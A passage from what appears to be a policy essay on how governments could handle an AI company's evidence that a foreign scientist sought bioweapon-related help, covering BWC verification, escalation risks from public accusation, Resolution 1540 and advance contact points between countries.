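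Suppose the foreign government replies that the scientist was working on a vaccine. The company's records can show what someone asked but not what anyone did in a laboratory. American officials could still ban exports to the institute or impose sanctions. They could also complain to the Security Council, where China or Russia could veto an investigation. Under the verification system that BWC members are still discussing, visitors could check the explanation at the institute, which would make a false one harder to maintain than a simple denial.

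A public accusation at this point could do harm. Nathan Paxton's September article for the Nuclear Threat Initiative draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who showed that rival leaders tend to assume the worst and let suspicion spread from one dispute to another. The other government might conclude that American companies were spying on its scientists, or that Washington was preparing an excuse for a weapons programme of its own. It would also ask for equal treatment. If a Chinese company blocked a question from an American military laboratory, Beijing could expect Washington to answer the same kind of enquiry, which no American official has publicly offered to do.

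The result could be different if the foreign government investigated and found that the scientist had acted alone. Resolution 1540 already obliges every state to outlaw such work, and the government would have its own reasons to stop it. INHR recommends sharing information about AI-enabled biological threats for counter-terrorism. In that case, a warning from an American AI company would be useful to the country that received it, which is the best reason to set up the contact points before anyone needs them.
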